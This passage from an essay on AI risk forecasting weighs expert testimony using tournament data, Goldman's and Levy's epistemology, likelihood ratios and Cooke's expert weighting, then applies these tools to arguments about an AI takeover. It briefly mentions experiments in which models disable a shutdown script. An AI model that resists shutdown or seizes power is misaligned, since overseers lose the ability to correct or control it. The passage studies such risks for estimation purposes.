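Forecasters can also be accurate about what AI can do and wrong about its effects on people. Those in the survey that Epoch AI analysed were close on most of the benchmarks, but they expected only half the revenue that AI companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating to "high" for the danger that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did so within the year. Three quarters of them also thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task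 would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, but their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show whether they are right about that.

### Whether better forecasters worry less

The two groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed most about the questions that nobody can score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Few people changed their minds during months of argument, even though they could win money by persuading others.

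The Forecasting Research Institute ranked the tournament's participants by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared this with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This result does not support the view, held by many commentators, that the lower numbers are more credible because superforecasters have better records.

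Skill may still matter. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and with so few it is hard to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. But the data don't show that the best forecasters have either refuted or vindicated the pessimists. The superforecasters' record doesn't support their very low estimate for premise 5, that humanity would lose power permanently, either, because they have never had feedback on a question like it.

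One other measure did favour the optimists. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. The organisers had hoped that this skill might be an early sign of long-run accuracy, but it may only show that someone understands the group's opinions.

The make-up of the groups also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement often worry about extinction. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. There were also few AI specialists, and only nine of them estimated when advanced AI would arrive (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

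Many of the answers may not reflect settled beliefs. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The chance by 2100 cannot be lower, because it includes all the years up to 2070. Grace's 2016 survey had a similar problem. Researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2061, but when she asked about every occupation, they said 2138.

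In a separate survey, when members of the public could answer in odds, such as one in a million, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower than when they answered in percentages. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but commenters on the announcement noted that nobody had measured it. An extinction estimate of 1% or 5% is therefore hard to compare with anyone else's without knowing how the question was worded.

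The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and one sceptical, and asked them to find questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The next questions from the 2022 tournament also resolve in 2030, including one on how many people in rich countries are in work or looking for it. It will then be possible to check whether people who forecast well over eight years worry more or less than the others.

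## Turning the findings into a weight

Most people who have to take a view on AI cannot wait until 2030 to learn which forecasters to believe. By now a reader may know that a speaker is distinguished in another field, that the speaker's argument has a gap, and that the speaker has hardly any forecasting record. The reader still has to decide how much these findings should change their mind.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

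The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- The arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- Whether other experts agree with them
- How other experts rate them, including their credentials
- Their interests and biases
- Their track records

A layperson can rarely check the technical premises of an expert's argument. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more. He gives much less weight to how quick and polished the answers are, because well-coached witnesses can sound that way too.

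He thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five, because laypeople may later be able to check a claim that only experts can check today. In 2001 ordinary people had no way to know whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. Laypeople can then also place some trust in that person's students and colleagues.

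The table shows how much of this evidence is still available for advanced AI.

| Kind of evidence | What remains for advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Most of it, though noticing a missing objection takes some knowledge |
| Agreement | Some, if people reached their views separately |
| Credentials | Useful for parts of the question, such as how training works |
| Interests | Most of it, since jobs and funding are often public, but nearly everyone has an interest |
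| Track record | Useful for short-range forecasts, but nobody has one on catastrophe |

Credentials lose the most weight because Goldman's chain of trust starts with people whose success outsiders have seen, and nobody has ever controlled a superintelligence. A doctorate in machine learning still connects its holder to people who built working systems, so it is a good reason to believe what the holder says about those systems.

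### Levy's objection

Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these five kinds of evidence but argues that using them well takes expertise that a layperson lacks. A well-prepared debater can easily seem more convincing than a genuine climate scientist. Counting the experts who agree helps only if they are independent enough, but scientists constantly rely on one another, and only a specialist can say how much reliance is healthy in a given field. Experts can also dispute a track record. They still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered death rates, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure. Levy adds that if a track record were easy to interpret, people would already have used it to settle the dispute.

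Levy thinks people mostly use such evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the professors they employ. Someone who doubts climate change does the same with different institutions, and checking credentials more carefully would not help. So Levy would rather make the signs of trustworthiness more accurate than teach people to choose experts. When cities grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules partly replaced reputation. He thinks public knowledge now needs something similar.

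Extending existing trust works badly for AI. A reader who trusts leading AI researchers has equal reason to trust Hinton, who warns of extinction, and LeCun, who dismisses the idea of a takeover. In 2016, extending trust this way would have led a medical student to follow Hinton's advice about radiology. Levy holds that it takes expertise even to recognize when experts have left their field, but the student could have asked a radiologist for a second opinion without any expertise. Levy's remark about records also fits AI poorly, because new results keep coming out. The scores from the 2022 tournament were published only in the past two years, so a reader may well be among the first to use them.

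Levy is right about the harder judgements, such as how far AI safety researchers depend on one another's opinions. Better signals would help with those, such as public scores for forecasters and strict disclosure rules for official panels, but they take years to establish. Until then, a reader who takes his objection seriously can give experts' opinions less weight.

### The arithmetic of testimony

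Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and then a source affirms it. How far the reader should move depends on how likely the source was to say this if the claim is true, compared with how likely if it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The rule for using it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false.

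If a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, its odds are 1 to 9. A good source that affirms 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 4. If that source affirms the claim, multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, or a chance of about 31%. An outsider who affirms 55% of true claims and 45% of false ones has a ratio of only 1.22. When several sources judge independently, their ratios can be multiplied together.

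| Who affirms the claim | Likelihood ratio | New chance, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One good source | 4 | 31% |
| One outsider | 1.22 | 12% |
| Ten independent outsiders | 7.4 | 45% |
| Ten outsiders who all repeat one of them | 1.22 | 12% |

It takes about seven independent outsiders to match one good source. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for people who comment on AI.

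If the good source denies the claim, the ratio is one quarter and the chance falls from 10% to 2.7%. Two equally good sources who disagree cancel out. Watson advises laypeople to suspend judgement when the specialists in a field disagree, which here means going back to 10%, the reader's estimate before hearing either source, rather than moving to 50%. A crowd of non-experts shouldn't break the tie, as Watson also says.

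Two experts may seem to disagree only because they are answering different questions. Watson gives the example of a British committee that declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15 because it was too uncertain about the vaccines' safety. The committee had considered medical risks and benefits. A few days later, the government authorized the vaccines after also considering harm to mental health and disruption to schools.

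The calculation can also include Levy's doubts. Suppose a reader thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a good source or no better than a coin toss. The chance that the speaker affirms a true claim is then the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%, and the chance that the speaker affirms a false one is 35%. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.9, and the reader's probability that the claim is true ends up at 17% instead of 31%.

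Readers also have to avoid counting an argument twice. Someone who has followed and accepted Pinker's reasoning about evolution has already changed their mind because of it. They should then give his opinion extra weight only on the points they couldn't check.

### Agreement between people who share a source

Ten people who agree can be worth as much as ten sources or as little as one. Goldman gives the rule for two people. If H is the claim, and X and Y mean that the first and second person affirm it, then their combined likelihood ratio is

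P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is the first person's ratio, and the second is what the other person adds. A disciple who believes whatever a guru believes will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second bracket equals 1 and the disciple adds nothing. The second bracket is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

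The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person's opinion can add weight even when it depends on someone else's. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her view with a logic exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. Lackey agrees that blind copying adds nothing. But if Chad first checks Beth's reasoning, or at least makes sure that she is good at logic, his agreement gives an observer some further reason to believe the answer.

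Barnett accepts this but thinks it leaves the usual principle intact. He argues that Chad adds nothing if an observer who knew Beth's answer and Chad's habits could have predicted with certainty that Chad would agree. The observer couldn't have been certain if Chad has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake. In that case, Chad always agrees when Beth is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, so the second bracket equals 2. Applied to the good source in the table, one such checker raises the chance from 31% to 47%, slightly more than ten independent outsiders achieve on their own.

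But being unpredictable doesn't make someone informative. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but his answer adds nothing to hers because the die has no connection with logic.

People can also be dependent in this sense without having met. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that no one misapplies. If they all say a chicken is male, the chance that they are right is still 90%, the same as for one person. Pinker, Zador and LeCun all argue that a drive to dominate comes from evolution, so a flaw in that argument would affect all three versions. The same goes for a thousand people who fear AI because *Superintelligence* convinced them. Each adds weight only to the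 extent that they would have noticed a mistake in the book.

Lackey is right about the cases, and Barnett's general account of them is better. When two people agree, a reader can ask whether the second would probably have noticed if the first had been wrong. A machine learning researcher who has repeated the relevant experiment is in a good position to notice an error, while Tyson was in a poor position to do so when he agreed with Soares on stage.

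Most agreement is partly independent. Suppose ten followers of the good source each copy it 70% of the time and otherwise judge as well as the outsider does. Each one's agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.04, and all ten raise the chance from 31% to 39%. Ten fully independent outsiders would have raised it to 77%.

### Interests and selection

A speaker's interests matter because they make the speaker more likely to say something even if it is false. Suppose a company leader would predict powerful AI 90% of the time if it were coming and 70% of the time if it were not. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1.3, so the prediction raises a 10% chance to only 12.5%. If the leader instead said powerful AI was a long way off, the ratio would be one third and the chance would fall to 3.6%. Statements that go against a speaker's interests deserve much more weight.

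Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. Some of this may be because companies chose to study their more promising drugs, but the difference is too large to ignore.

It is hard to find anyone in the debate about AI without a vested interest. Company leaders gain when people believe that AI will soon be powerful, because that attracts investors and staff. Even their warnings can serve this interest, since a product that might take over the world sounds valuable. An interest is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but not to believe the opposite. In Todd's grading, company leaders' recent forecasts proved only slightly too optimistic.

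Safety researchers gain grants, jobs and readers if people believe in the danger, and some would need a new career if they decided there was none. Critics also have positions to defend. Pinker has publicly argued against AI doom since at least 2015, and changing his mind now would be embarrassing. Soares would find it equally awkward to retract a book that says superintelligence would kill everyone.

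Goldman points out that outsiders have more trouble detecting a bias when a whole field shares it, because the other experts they would consult have it too. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

Selection can distort a field's opinion even if every member is honest. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for danger from AI and it convinces 100 of them. If 80% of the convinced and 5% of the rest go on to work on the problem, the field will have 125 members, of whom 64% are convinced. Only about 2% of the other 875 are convinced. A survey of either group alone would be misleading about how many people the case convinces.

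*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged how severe various AI risks were. One way to qualify was to have spent at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI research laboratory, a policy think tank or an organisation working on AI governance or safety. This is a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but someone who looked into the dangers of AI, decided they were overblown and returned to another career would probably not have qualified. The organisers did recruit widely, including specialists in ethics, policy and risk management, so this group is more mixed than the one in the invented example.

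Selection alone doesn't show that a field is wrong. People who think earthquakes are dangerous are presumably more likely to become seismologists, and earthquakes are dangerous. A reader can learn more from people who changed their minds after years in the field, because their reasons for joining can't explain the change.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The ratios used so far have been guesses. Since the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues have developed a way to base experts' weights on measurements:

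1. Analysts write the questions they want answered, plus a set of test questions (often about ten) from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts know them or will soon find out.
2. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.
3. The analysts score each expert on the test questions. One score measures whether the true values fall inside the ranges about as often as they should, and the other measures how narrow the ranges are.
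4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually dropping experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold. They then use the weights to combine the answers to the real questions.

If an expert is well calibrated, about one true value in ten test questions should fall outside their 90% ranges. Three or more will fall outside by chance in about 7% of such tests. Seven or more will do so in only about one test in 110,000, so an expert who misses seven is almost certainly overconfident.

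*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. Analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200, but the experts' middle estimates averaged 533. When the analysts instead combined the experts' full ranges, the middle of the result was close to 200, with or without weighting the experts by performance.

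Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies involving 530 experts, about three quarters of whom failed the accuracy test. They calculated performance weights from 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about once in five million times.

They also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones. By luck alone, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

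The practical gain from performance weighting is smaller than these results may suggest. Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically produced errors 65% larger than performance weighting did, and 46% larger than combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, and the performance weights reduced the typical error by about a further tenth.

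Cooke invented the method and co-wrote these evaluations, so he has an interest in the result, though he has published the data for others to check. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes an early test by a researcher named Clemen, who found that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights, and checked how well the weighted experts answered the missing question. Colson and Cooke object that removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, just before the method has to answer it. The objection is sound, but in their own results on new questions, the weighted combinations were less statistically accurate than the equal ones and scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower.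 Giving up accuracy for narrower ranges could be a bad trade when the subject is a catastrophe and people may already be overconfident.

The method works only if people who do well on the test questions also do well on the real ones. As Colson and Cooke acknowledge, this is hard to confirm even in ordinary studies, because analysts rarely learn the answers to the real questions. The link is plausible for food poisoning, where both sets of questions concern the same bacteria. Analysts could also write reasonable test questions for some of Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking AI, such as what the best model will score on a benchmark next year, or how often models will disable a shutdown script in a new experiment. But it is hard to think of a test question that resembles whether humanity will permanently lose power. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the scored questions had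 almost no relation to how worried they were about the long term.

People who estimate AI risks have so far found only partial solutions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate how much a language model would change particular numbers in a harmful scenario. It gives them simple calibration exercises and has superforecasters question their reasoning. These are much better questions to put to an expert than the chance of extinction, but someone still has to check the answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, calls checking estimates against what happens "a key unresolved challenge". It adds that few experts know both AI development and the area of risk, such as cyberattacks. The effort required is also a problem, and Hanea and Nane describe Cooke's method as "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical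 Model*.

### One outsider's argument through every step

We can now apply all seven steps to Pinker's argument about the drive to dominate. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that AI will permanently take power from humanity. Before checking anything, the reader treats Pinker as a good source, so his claim that stories of a takeover have no basis lowers the estimate to 2.7%. In the table, the weight of his denial is how many times more likely he would be to deny a takeover if none were coming than if one were. A weight of 1 means his denial leaves the estimate unchanged.

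| Step | What the reader finds | Weight of his denial | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | A distinguished professor rejects the idea | 4 | 2.7% |
| 1. Split the argument | It makes separate claims about human motives, AI training and takeovers | 4 | 2.7% |
| 2. Check the field | Only the claim about human motives belongs to psychology | 1.2 to 1.9 | 5.6% to 8.3% |
| 3. Identify the expertise | He is a contributory expert in psychology, with no clear sign of immersion in AI safety | 1 to 1.5 | 6.9% to 10% |
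| 4. Test the intuition | He is right about the drive to dominate, but a takeover doesn't require one | 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% to 10% |
| 5. Look for a field of experts | One exists and is more worried, but selection affects its opinion; the 10% already allows for this | 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% to 10% |
| 6. Read the record | Nobody has had feedback on takeovers | 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% to 10% |
| 7. Combine | Others who use the same argument add little, and he has a long-held position to defend | 1 to 1.5 | About 3% to 10% |

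The weights are judgements, and another careful reader might choose somewhat different ones. The upper weight in step 2 is for a speaker who may be a good source or no better than chance, and the lower weight is for the outsider.

Step 4, unlike the others, concerns the argument itself. A reader who had feared that intelligent machines would crave power, as ambitious people do, should drop that fear. If it accounted for half of their worry, the chance falls from 10% to about 5%, and giving Pinker's word a weight of 1.5 lowers it to 3.4%. A reader who, like Soares, was worried about indifferent machines may stay at 10%.

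Checking the field changes the result most. It cuts the weight of Pinker's denial by more than half and makes the estimated chance of a takeover two to three times higher than if the reader simply deferred to him. Testing the intuition has the second-largest effect and accounts for about half the width of the final range.

Alexander, whom Pinker was answering, is also an outsider by profession. If we give his opinion a weight between 1.2 and 1.5, his belief in a serious danger raises a 10% chance to between 12% and 14%. Someone who started at 10% and heard only the two men's conclusions would end up close to 10%.

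The starting figure matters more than any of the seven steps. With the same weights, Pinker's argument would leave a reader who began at 1% with an estimate between 0.3% and 1%, and one who began at 30% with an estimate between about 11% and 30%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on whether a first AI disaster would grow into a permanent loss of power. A reader who wants a better estimate would gain more from asking specialists in politics, security and military strategy about that question than from settling how far to trust Pinker.
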